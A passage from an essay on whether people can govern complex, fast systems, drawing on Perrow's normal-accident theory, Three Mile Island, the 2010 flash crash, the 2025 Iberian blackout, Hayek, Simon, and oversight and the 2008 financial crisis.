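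Johnson and colleagues think that below about a second the market becomes a different system, in which machines alone set the prices. The sizes of the longer events follow a power law, as ordinary price movements do, meaning that large changes are rarer than small ones by a fixed rule. The fit breaks down when events shorter than about the limit of human reaction time are included.

Johnson and colleagues explain the sudden jumps and the change in pattern with a model in which traders choose strategies that respond to the last few price movements. If strategies use the last m movements, there are 2^(m+1) distinct ones. Programs that must act in milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small. With m at 3, there are only 16 strategies, so a thousand programs would average about sixty per strategy, and programs with the same strategy buy or sell together. When people are trading too, they assume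 that strategies outnumber traders, so this crowding is rare. The model reproduces both the jumps and the change in pattern. But the researchers did not know who had made each trade, and they accept that there may be other explanations.

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied the same definition of an ultrafast extreme event to 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 shares in both groups, and compared the results with earlier ones for 2007 and 2008. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when traders who had bet on falling prices were rushing to buy shares back. Without those 444, the 2021 total would still be nearly double the 2014 total, but two years are too few to show a trend.

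The recoveries looked much the same in every period. Some prices returned to their starting point after a single trade, but most initially stayed near the extreme they had reached. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a price would recover almost fully or only partly. In 2021, prices that had jumped up were less likely to return than prices that had fallen, perhaps because the market was rising and traders were content with the higher price.

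Researchers disagree about what causes these events. Some blame high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Others blame the division of trading among many exchanges, or orders that sweep through several exchanges at once. In the 2007 and 2008 data, 60 per cent of the events were each set off by a single large order, which a person could have placed. Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause is a brief shortage of offers to buy or sell. When traders cancel their offers, they leave gaps between the remaining prices, so even a small order can move the price a long way.

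Their evidence fits this account. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began, the largest jumps tended to involve little trading, and most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when offers are scarce. Their conclusion that it doesn't matter whether people or machines are trading is weaker, because they could not see who was trading either, and programs were already doing much of the trading in 2007. They also lacked the full list of outstanding offers and do not rule out other causes.

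On both accounts, people cannot step in during such an event. But a one per cent change in the price of one share usually does little damage, and the market kept working despite thousands of them. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people had no operational control over these jumps but could still have strategic control over the market.

### Rules made beforehand

Markets have no real-time controller, as Johnson and colleagues point out, so keeping them within bounds depends on choosing good trading rules. Samuel made much the same point in reply to Wiener, arguing that people control a machine through the instructions they give it.

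A fire sprinkler shows how a rule made in advance avoids both limits on human speed. Heat opens the valve directly, so nobody has to notice the fire or take in information about it. The designer worked out what should happen years earlier, with as much time as necessary. But the designer had to foresee where fires would start, how hot they would get and what water would do to them. A kitchen sprinkler will spray a pan of burning oil, even though water makes that fire much worse. The designer also had to choose the right goal because, as Wiener warned, nobody can correct it once a fast process is under way.

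The people who set a system's rules can achieve more when they know more about it. Johnson and colleagues show this in their model of the market by adding traders to prevent a crash. If regulators know almost nothing about the strategies in use, they can add traders with random strategies, which reduces price swings by a factor of at most 1.4. If they know which strategies are most popular, they can add traders who do the opposite, which reduces the swings by a factor of about ten. If they know how many traders hold each combination of strategies, they can avoid the crash altogether by adding a few traders in the right places. Regulators of real markets probably seldom know that much.

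Regulators also need to know what causes the jumps. If too many programs share the same few strategies, a rule should encourage variety. If the trouble is a shortage of offers, variety may not help, and regulators might instead require traders to leave each offer open for at least half a second. But traders who can't withdraw an offer quickly may have to honour an out-of-date price, so they might make fewer offers, which could worsen the shortage. Johnson and colleagues add that a rule meant to calm prices within the day could cause trouble over months or years, and vice versa. Their evidence for a link between short-term and long-term instability is only suggestive. The ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions, the kind of firm at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

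Making rules in advance therefore gives people more time to understand a system, though they still need to understand it. They can study one event afterward and change the rules before the next, as long as the damage in between is tolerable. Small price jumps are well suited to this because they are frequent and each does little harm. Even so, researchers were still arguing about the causes in 2025, more than a decade after Johnson and colleagues described the jumps. A rule that limits the damage whatever the cause, such as a pause in trading after a large price change, requires less foresight. Someone must still decide beforehand how large a change should trigger the pause and what will happen when trading resumes.

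## What happens when a system fails faster than its operators can understand it?

Rules made in advance cover only the failures that somebody foresaw. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems nobody can foresee enough of the possible failures, so people should expect occasional disasters however carefully they train the staff and maintain the equipment. He began developing the idea in a paper for President Carter's commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. That accident, the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025 are useful tests of his argument because official investigators reconstructed all three in detail.

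### Why some accidents may be normal

Perrow thought the danger comes from two properties together. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, which lets a failure spread before anyone can step in. A bread factory is tightly coupled because dough can't be left standing, but when the oven stops everybody can see where the trouble is. A university has plenty of unplanned interactions, but its staff usually have weeks to sort them out. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small faults will sooner or later combine in a way the operators can't understand until it is too late. Extra safety devices help only partly, since each adds parts that can interact with the rest. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because he thought they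 were frequent.

Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing such a system. When parts interact in unexpected ways, the people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, because no manual covers their situation. When failures spread quickly, everyone needs to carry out prescribed steps at once and without question. An organisation can't easily train people to do both. Perrow concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and keep other risky technologies only under tighter limits.

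### Three Mile Island: an open valve

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water in a closed circuit, and that water boiled a separate supply in the steam generators. At 36 seconds past four on the morning of 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the closed circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and after 8 seconds the reactor shut itself down. Everything had worked as designed up to that point, but the relief valve then stuck open.

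| Time since the pumps stopped | In the reactor circuit | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve fails to close | A light shows that the power holding the valve open has gone off, so operators assume it is shut |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and add about 3,800 litres a minute | Pressure is falling, but the water level in one tank is rising |
| 4½ minutes | Water is still escaping | Operators stop one emergency pump and cut the other to under a tenth of that rate |
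| 5½ minutes | The remaining water starts to boil | The level rises further, which operators take as a sign of plenty of water |
| 1 hour 13 minutes | The main pumps shake because steam is passing through them | Operators begin switching them off to protect them |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Someone closes a backup valve |

The operators had plenty of information. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, one of the men on duty, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The reading that misled them came from the pressurizer, a tank whose water level normally showed how full the circuit was. Water moved up into the tank because there was a hole at the top and steam was forming in the reactor, so the level rose while the circuit emptied. They had been trained to avoid filling the circuit completely, because its pressure then becomes hard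 to control, so they cut the emergency water supply and even drained water out.

The operators also explained away the other clues. Under one of the plant's procedures, a temperature of 93°C in the pipe below the relief valve meant that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 141°C. But a valve there had leaked for so long that they were used to high readings. When they learned that almost two metres of water had collected in the basement of the reactor building, they turned off the pumps that were removing it because they didn't know where the water came from.

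Nobody established why operators closed the backup valve at 6:22. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. They still had not understood what was wrong, since they took almost another hour to turn the emergency pumps up again. At 1:50 that afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded. People in the control room thought the thud was a ventilation damper slamming shut, and did not recognise it as an explosion until the next day. Stable cooling returned that first evening, after operators restarted one of the main pumps. Engineers learned years later that about half of the core had melted.

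The operators' confusion fits Perrow's account well, but the coupling was looser than his theory suggests. For well over an hour, the operators could have kept the accident minor by closing the backup valve. Leaving the emergency pumps alone would also have done so. Neither step required understanding the whole plant. The operators needed to know that one valve was open, but their panel showed only whether the valve had power.

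They could also have learned this from an earlier accident at another plant. The President's Commission found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too, operators saw the water level rising and wrongly cut the emergency water supply. But the plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, so some people already understood the interaction that baffled the operators at Three Mile Island in March 1979. But neither organisation made sure that operators at other plants knew what to do.

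### The flash crash: a pause of five seconds

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

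High volume usually means that a market can absorb more sales, but here high-speed trading firms were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers. In the fourteen seconds before trading stopped, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

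Traders could see every price to the fraction of a second, but not who was selling or why. Some suspected faulty data, while others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because waiting orders would have pushed the price past a set limit. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying, and the price began to recover.

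Nobody could have explained the fall during those five seconds. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces an argument by the regulators' staff that a pause gives people time to rethink their strategies and lets programs reset. A pause also lets buy orders accumulate while no sales use them up.

The program's record supports that explanation. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and it kept selling until 2:51 in a rising market. More than half of the order went through after the pause. Since the pause didn't stop the big seller, it probably worked by breaking up the rapid reselling and giving buyers a chance to return. One episode can't prove this, because prices had fallen far enough that bargain hunters might have come back anyway.

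Pauses also did harm that afternoon. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy individual shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too fast. Unlike the E-mini pause, which stopped buyers and sellers together, these pauses removed mainly buyers. Sell orders kept arriving, and some met only placeholder bids, which firms had entered to satisfy a rule and never expected to honour. A few well-known shares therefore sold for a cent.

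Agreeing on an explanation took much longer than the recovery. Twelve days after the crash, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, offered only working hypotheses, six by the count in Euromoney's *FX comment*. On 30 September the staff gave the large sell order a central role in their explanation. The Chicago exchange objected the next day that the order had made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it was running. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. The pause had therefore helped to end an event whose causes people were still disputing five years later.

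### Spain and Portugal: ninety seconds

Electricity grid operators have to keep both frequency and voltage steady. Frequency depends on the balance between generation and consumption across the whole network. Voltage, which is a little like the pressure in a water main, depends more on local conditions. It tends to rise when lines carry little power, and operators can lower it by connecting large coils called shunt reactors. Some power plants can also raise or lower it. Spain's main network is meant to run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), with an upper limit of 435.

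On the evening before the blackout, a plant due to help control voltage in the south-west broke down, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). Voltages varied more than usual the next morning but stayed within limits. For nearly five minutes from 12:03, power swung back and forth across the peninsula about every second and a half. At 12:19 a slower, larger swing began between Spain and Portugal on one side and the rest of Europe on the other.

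The operators recognised these swings and followed a procedure they had agreed with their French counterparts. They reduced exports and connected more lines, and both swings died away. But these steps also left each line carrying less power, which raised the voltage. The swings had at times pulled the voltage down, so between 12:04 and 12:24 the operators disconnected eight reactors to support it. The voltage then climbed, and by 12:28 they had reconnected five of them. They also looked for a plant in the south that could help control the voltage, but the quickest to start needed an hour and a half.

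At 12:30 the swings were over and the voltage was between 410 and 420 kV and falling. The operators had no reading above its limit. *The SO presents its report* (2025), published by Red Eléctrica, the company that runs the Spanish grid, states that the company's daily plans assumed every power plant would control voltage as the regulations required, but one group of plants had not.

At 12:32 the voltage began to rise everywhere. At one substation it went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. Then the overvoltage protection on a transformer in Granada disconnected a group of wind and solar plants. Those plants had been holding the voltage down, so losing them pushed it up further, and 19 seconds later more plants dropped out in Badajoz. Within another two seconds the voltage was above the level that plants are required to withstand, and plants disconnected one after another. Most of the collapse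 took about five seconds, and by 12:33:30 the peninsula had no power.

Red Eléctrica's operators could lower the voltage by connecting reactors, and had done so minutes earlier. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), written for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. An automatic defence began cutting off customers in stages within seconds as the frequency fell, but it was designed for shortages of power. It could not stop this collapse, because cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

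Investigators took almost eleven months to explain the blackout. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reported that in October 2025 they could describe what had happened but not why, and still lacked data from some Spanish companies. The ENTSO-E panel finished in March 2026 and found no single cause. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) traced the collapse to overlooked interactions between the power swings and voltage. The collapse had no precedent in Europe, where most earlier large blackouts began when overloaded lines switched off one after another.

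This sounds much like what Perrow predicted, except that he had put power grids among the systems whose parts interact in simple, visible ways, which was reasonable in 1984. The Spanish energy regulator CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) describes a grid that for many years had a limited number of large plants and predictable voltages. It now has many small plants, which connect through electronics and often share a link to the network. A system can therefore become more complex in Perrow's sense while its operators keep using limits and habits from when it was simpler.

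### Organisations that seldom fail

Several researchers thought Perrow had underrated what organisations can do. One was Todd La Porte, who had warned in the 1970s that regulation fails when technical organisations grow too large and complex. In the 1980s he worked with Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, and with the psychologist Karl Weick, to study organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They spent long periods on American aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centres. A carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, among fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors are barely twenty and will soon leave for another posting.

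The researchers found that these organisations escape Perrow's dilemma by switching between ways of working. In quiet periods, a carrier's crew follows rank and written rules. When flying becomes intense, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank, and any sailor who sees a danger can stop flight operations without asking. Crews can switch because they have practised constantly and share the same routines.

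It is harder to say how far the finding extends. The researchers chose these organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so they could not show which habits made the organisations safe. The US Navy had also learned some of its caution from disasters, including a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* that killed 134 people in 1967. Carrier crews also land aircraft every flying day, whereas the operators in Spain had never seen a collapse caused by high voltage.

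Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the record to favour the reliability researchers, because the military had put enormous effort into safety and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. But the archives contained a long series of near misses. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

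Another of Sagan's cases shows how a backup can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if a weapon had exploded, commanders in the United States might have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, which was what they expected in a Soviet attack.

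La Porte replied that none of these incidents had led to a nuclear explosion, which might equally be a sign that the safeguards worked. The record can't settle this, because even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 7 per cent every year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of forty years passing without one. Few people would call a system with that level of risk safe. Sagan's near misses are better evidence than the clean record because they show how many defences failed each time, though judgement is still needed about how close the last defence came to failing.

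Perrow had no scale for complexity or coupling and placed systems on his chart by judgment, so it is tempting to call a system complex after it has had a surprising accident. In one of the few attempts to measure these properties, Frederick Wolf studied oil refineries and found that more complex ones accidentally released hazardous substances more often. That supports Perrow's theory, but complex refineries also have more parts that can break, which could also explain the result.

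Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins add that the theory covers few real disasters, and that even Three Mile Island had ordinary causes, including a valve known to be unreliable and a warning that nobody passed on. Perrow accepted that most accidents come from ordinary failures, and did not count the gas leak at Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents. I think the critics are right about how Three Mile Island could have been prevented, since passing on the lesson of Davis-Besse might well have been enough. But passing on lessons doesn't help people facing a combination of failures that has never happened before.

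### Changing the system instead of the operator

If operators can't understand a new failure in time, designers can try to give them more time or limit how far the failure spreads. The simplest way is to build in slack. According to ENTSO-E, Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV, close to the level at which plants disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. A lower limit would have left more room for error, but only if operators or equipment could respond before the voltage rose through the extra margin. At the rate it rose after 12:32, an extra 15 kV would have taken about a minute, which is little time for people who have to connect equipment by hand. Slack also costs money, because it means paying for plants to stand ready on days when nothing goes wrong.

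Some designers of nuclear plants give operators time to understand an accident before they have to act. In Germany, designers follow a 30-minute rule, which requires safety systems to handle the first half hour without the operators' help. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island could have done much the same if the operators had left them running, but they would have needed more than half an hour to work out what was wrong.

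Designers can also divide a system into parts that can separate, using the weak links that Herbert Simon thought most complex systems have. At 12:33:21 the lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically, which protected the rest of Europe's grid but could not save the part that was cut off. Automatic cut-outs can also spread a failure when each protects only its own equipment. Every plant that disconnected in Spain avoided damage from high voltage but raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

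Red Eléctrica and the European investigators therefore want many more plants, including wind and solar ones, to adjust the voltage automatically as it changes. The plants would respond quickly where the trouble starts, without waiting for the control room. This would also add thousands of controllers that might interact, so someone has to test how they behave together.

Markets offer more evidence about pauses, because regulators have tried several kinds. In June 2010 the American market regulator approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. A later system prevents trades outside a moving band of prices and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. On 24 August 2015 it produced almost 1,300 pauses. Many were in funds that hold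 baskets of shares, and traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth because trading in some of those shares was also paused.

A pause can also speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the markets reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour. When they reopened, investors hurried to sell before the markets could close for the day, and prices fell to the second limit in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four days. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the gap between the two limits gave investors a good reason to rush. The Chicago pause gave traders no such reason, because it lasted five seconds and few of them expected it.

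Trading does not always calm down after a halt. Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar periods in which trading had continued, and found that volume and price swings were higher after the halts. A fair comparison is difficult because exchanges tend to stop trading when important news arrives, but the result is a reason not to assume that every pause will help.

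Other exchanges slow trading continuously. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, describes an American exchange that passes orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, delaying them by 350 microseconds. The delay is meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. It does not make trading slow enough for people to follow, since a person needs about a second to react, almost 3,000 times as long as the delay.

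Johnson warned that nobody knew how deliberate delays would affect the market as a whole. In one half-second of trading in a Canadian oil company's shares, late price reports arrived in three bunches, and the price moved sharply a few milliseconds after each one. He suggested that programs relying on the slower reports mistook each bunch for a burst of new activity. This is only one example, and the timing could be coincidence, but it shows how a delay might itself create a false signal.

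Evidence from Canada on the effects of slowing trading is mixed. In 2015 the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by a few milliseconds, but let some traders who posted prices avoid the delay. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that this helped those traders but raised costs across the wider market. Researchers at the Bank of Canada examined the same change and found no effect on market-wide costs. The effect of a delay may depend as much on who is exempt as on how long it lasts.

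Stopping a market for five seconds does little harm, because shares don't deteriorate while nobody trades them. Other systems aren't safe even when stopped. A shut-down reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6 per cent of its former output, which at Three Mile Island came to some 160 megawatts. When a grid stops, hospitals have to run on generators, trains are stranded between stations, and operators need electricity to restart most power plants. After the 2025 blackout, they had to begin with a few plants that can start without outside power and build small working networks around them. Some attempts failed. The collapse had taken ninety seconds, but the Spanish transmission network was not fully restored until four the next morning, more than fifteen hours later, according to Power Peak Digest.

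Designers of such systems have to provide a reduced way of running that stays safe enough while people find out what went wrong. Aircraft, for example, can circle in a holding pattern as long as they have fuel. Three Mile Island had a similar fallback, in which hot water would circulate through the reactor without pumps. The operators tried it on the morning of the accident, but it failed because it needed a circuit full of water, and steam and gas had replaced the lost water.

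## Can a group govern what none of its members understands?

The nuclear industry as a whole had the knowledge that would have stopped the accident at Three Mile Island, but the operators on duty did not. The second step of the argument, that the people who govern a system must understand it, does not specify whether any one of them must understand all of it. Winner worried that nobody could do so any longer, while Lindblom thought a society could manage with many people who each understood a little. Whether Lindblom was right depends on how those people pass on what they know and on who notices when they fail to do so.

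### Prices without a planner

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that most of the knowledge an economy depends on never comes together in one place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just become vacant. These facts change daily. A planning office that gathered them as statistics would have to lump together goods that differ in place or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

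Prices let people act on such facts without learning them. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer. Almost none of them know why tin has become more expensive, and they don't need to. Hayek thought the market works as a whole because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap".

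That is enough for a canner deciding how much tin to buy this month. But a canner thinking of rebuilding the factory to use aluminium has to judge whether the shortage will last one year or twenty, which depends on its cause.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) set out how much anyone can predict about such a system. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can predict what kinds of moves the players will make but not who will win, because that depends on the state of each player's attention, lungs and muscles throughout the game. Hayek called such general forecasts pattern predictions. An economist can predict that a low legal limit on rents will cause a shortage of flats, but not which families will go without. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this a data problem, since economists may have a model but no hope of getting the numbers it requires.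 Hayek concluded that people should provide the right conditions for society to grow, as a gardener does for plants, rather than try to shape it as a craftsman shapes a pot.

He was arguing against central direction, so his argument offers limited help to people who want to govern complex systems. Nobody in the tin example decided how much tin the world should use. The example shows that order can arise without anyone governing, but it doesn't show that people can govern what they don't understand.

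Governments can still govern through prices. Suppose a government wants tin use to fall by a tenth. It can tax tin, measure total use a year later, and raise the tax if use hasn't fallen enough, without learning which canneries cut back. Officials can tell which way to move the tax from the pattern prediction that people buy less of a thing when it costs more. But they need a reliable total, and they have to wait for people to adjust before changing the tax again, or they will repeat the mistake of the shop manager who kept reordering the same lamps.

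People inside a government often have no prices to guide them. Wible (2025), reviewing a book that extends Hayek's ideas to institutions, observes that science and government work quite differently from markets, and that Hayek had less success applying his theory to government.

### Dividing the system

People can also split a system into parts and give each part to someone who understands it. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* uses a parable to explain why this is so often possible. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit in his hands.

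Suppose there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption while either man is fitting a part. The chance of fitting n parts in a row is then 0.99^n. Counting the wasted work, the average number of fittings it takes to finish a unit of n parts is

(1/0.99^n − 1) / 0.01

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each unit | 1,000 | 10 |
| Units to complete for each watch | 1 | 111 |
| Chance of finishing a unit without interruption | 43 in a million | 90 in a hundred |
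| Average fittings per unit | 2.3 million | 10.6 |
| Average fittings per watch | 2.3 million | 1,170 |

If each part takes ten seconds to fit, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs almost nine months of working day and night, about 2,000 times as long. Simon's figure was 4,000 because his rough calculation counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts reach all ten.

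Simon inferred that complex things are usually built from stable parts, because those built any other way rarely have time to form. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in each room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms continue to differ for days. Once the cubicles in each room match, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building. A caretaker can look after the cubicles in each room, and the building's manager needs only one temperature reading from each caretaker.

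To divide the work, people must also be able to tell whether their own part is right. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, and ten burglars could take a dial each. Without the clicks, sharing out the dials would be useless, because nobody could tell whether their own dial was right until all ten were.

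The division fails when effects cross the boundaries. If someone props open the doors between the rooms, each caretaker's heating changes the temperature in the neighbouring rooms, and if a cubicle catches fire, the room's average temperature is the wrong thing to watch. The philosopher Paul Cilliers objects more generally that in a complex system, nobody can be sure that a link they left out as insignificant really was. He still accepts simplified models, and it can still make sense to divide systems into parts, but the links need continued checking. This is especially true because some links are weak in ordinary years and strong in a crisis, so records from ordinary years will make a division look sound even when it is about to fail.

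### Relying on one another

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on large naval ships, where team members routinely check the links between their jobs. One person can navigate on the open sea, but near a harbour the calculations may be too much for anyone alone. Every few minutes, sailors on the two sides of the ship read the bearings of three landmarks. Another sailor records the readings, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart.

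Two lines would be enough to fix the ship's position, but they nearly always cross somewhere, so a wrong bearing would look as good as a right one. A third line turns the crossing into a small triangle, which grows if one of the bearings is wrong.

The teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught and corrected virtually all of them before they affected the result. Sailors start by taking bearings and work their way up to plotting, so whoever receives a number has usually done the job that produced it. They also overhear one another. Some ships have an evaluator, who does none of the calculations but checks whether the results fit the world outside. But the sailors taking bearings often read out three digits without thinking of them as a direction, and so missed errors they could have recognised. A team under a heavy workload probably also makes more mistakes and has less attention for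 catching them.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a navigation team whose main compass failed as their ship was entering harbour. Somebody now had to add up four numbers for every landmark. The men gradually fell into an efficient way of sharing the sums, although none of them had planned it, and Hutchins concluded that the organisation had found the solution before any of its members did. The men hadn't noticed how they were dividing the work, but the senior members understood navigation perfectly well. The case is evidence that a group can do work that is too much for one person to do in time, but not that it can do work nobody understands.

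*Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, discusses a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how long certain short-lived particles last. None of the authors could have done the experiment alone, and many of them would not have known how the others had arrived at a given number. In Hardwig's view, either each physicist knows the result without having most of the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Either way, someone who believes only what they can check personally will know less than someone who trusts the right colleagues.

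That leaves the problem of finding the right colleagues. Hayek remarked in 1945 that handing a question to experts moves the difficulty to choosing the experts, and in 1974 that laypeople often can't tell good scientific claims from bad ones. Physicists can partly judge one another because their fields overlap, as the sailors' jobs do, but a citizen choosing between two economists has no such overlap. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, pointed out in 2001 that outsiders can sometimes check results instead. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would. This works for experts who make many predictions that can soon be checked, but not for someone who predicts a banking crisis once in a career.

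Agreement among experts can mislead too. If three checkers each miss one error in ten, independently of one another, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and miss the same errors, one in ten gets through.

### Waiting for complaints

Legislators depend on government agencies whose work they have neither the time nor the expertise to follow. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of overseeing these agencies. In "police patrols", legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions, then wait for complaints. For example, legislators might let people who live beside a river see a factory's discharge permit and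 sue over it, without reading the permit themselves.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of the American Congress conducted few patrols because they preferred alarms, not because they were neglecting their duty, as critics had thought. According to Magazinnik's summary of their case in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, alarms require almost nothing of legislators and direct their attention to the matters that voters care about.

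*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews the problems later researchers found with this idea. People complain selectively. Students protest to a professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but not when the marks are too high, so an agency that hands out too many benefits may receive no complaints. Someone with extreme views may complain so often that the overseer stops listening. Cameron and Gordon extend the idea to elections, where the challenger has a strong incentive to expose an incumbent's failures. They conclude that the challenger's accusations help voters only if voters can verify them with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake.

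Alarms also depend on victims who can recognise the harm. Suppose a chemical in a town's water raises the number of people who develop a certain cancer from 40 to 50 a decade. The water made ten people ill, but none of the fifty can tell whether they are among the ten. To discover the problem, a patrol has to count cases across the whole town.

### The crisis of 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2008, American lenders made home loans to many people who were unlikely to repay them, and sold the loans to banks. The banks pooled thousands of loans and sold slices of each pool to investors, with losses falling on the riskiest slices first. They then combined slices from many pools into new pools and sliced these too. Rating agencies judged how safe each slice was, and the insurer American International Group (AIG) promised to cover losses on some of the safest. Each firm had specialists in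 its own step, but house prices affected every step at once, and they began to fall in 2006.

Much of the local knowledge that Hayek valued did exist. Some brokers knew which borrowers had invented their incomes. But brokers earned their fee when the loan went through, and somebody else bore any loss, so what they knew had little effect on the price of the securities. Investors who suspected the truth found it hard to bet against those securities until 2005, when banks agreed on a standard contract for doing so. Hayek's admirers can fairly reply that this was hardly a free market. Investors expected the government to back the two largest buyers of mortgages, and regulators had written credit ratings into their rules. Either way, prices reflect what people know only if those people gain or lose by acting on it.

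Rating agencies judged the safest slices as if the housing market were nearly decomposable. A loan in Florida and a loan in Nevada looked almost independent, because house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s. Suppose a slice loses money only if all five loans in a small pool default, and each loan has a one in ten chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the slice loses money once in 100,000 cases, but if the loans default only together, in a nationwide fall in prices, it loses money once in ten. Real pools were far larger and the dependence was less complete, but the ratings relied on the same kind of reasoning. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Investors around the world had relied on the same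 few agencies, so they made the same mistake. The agencies had a good record with company bonds, but that was a poor guide to how well they would rate products with hardly any history.

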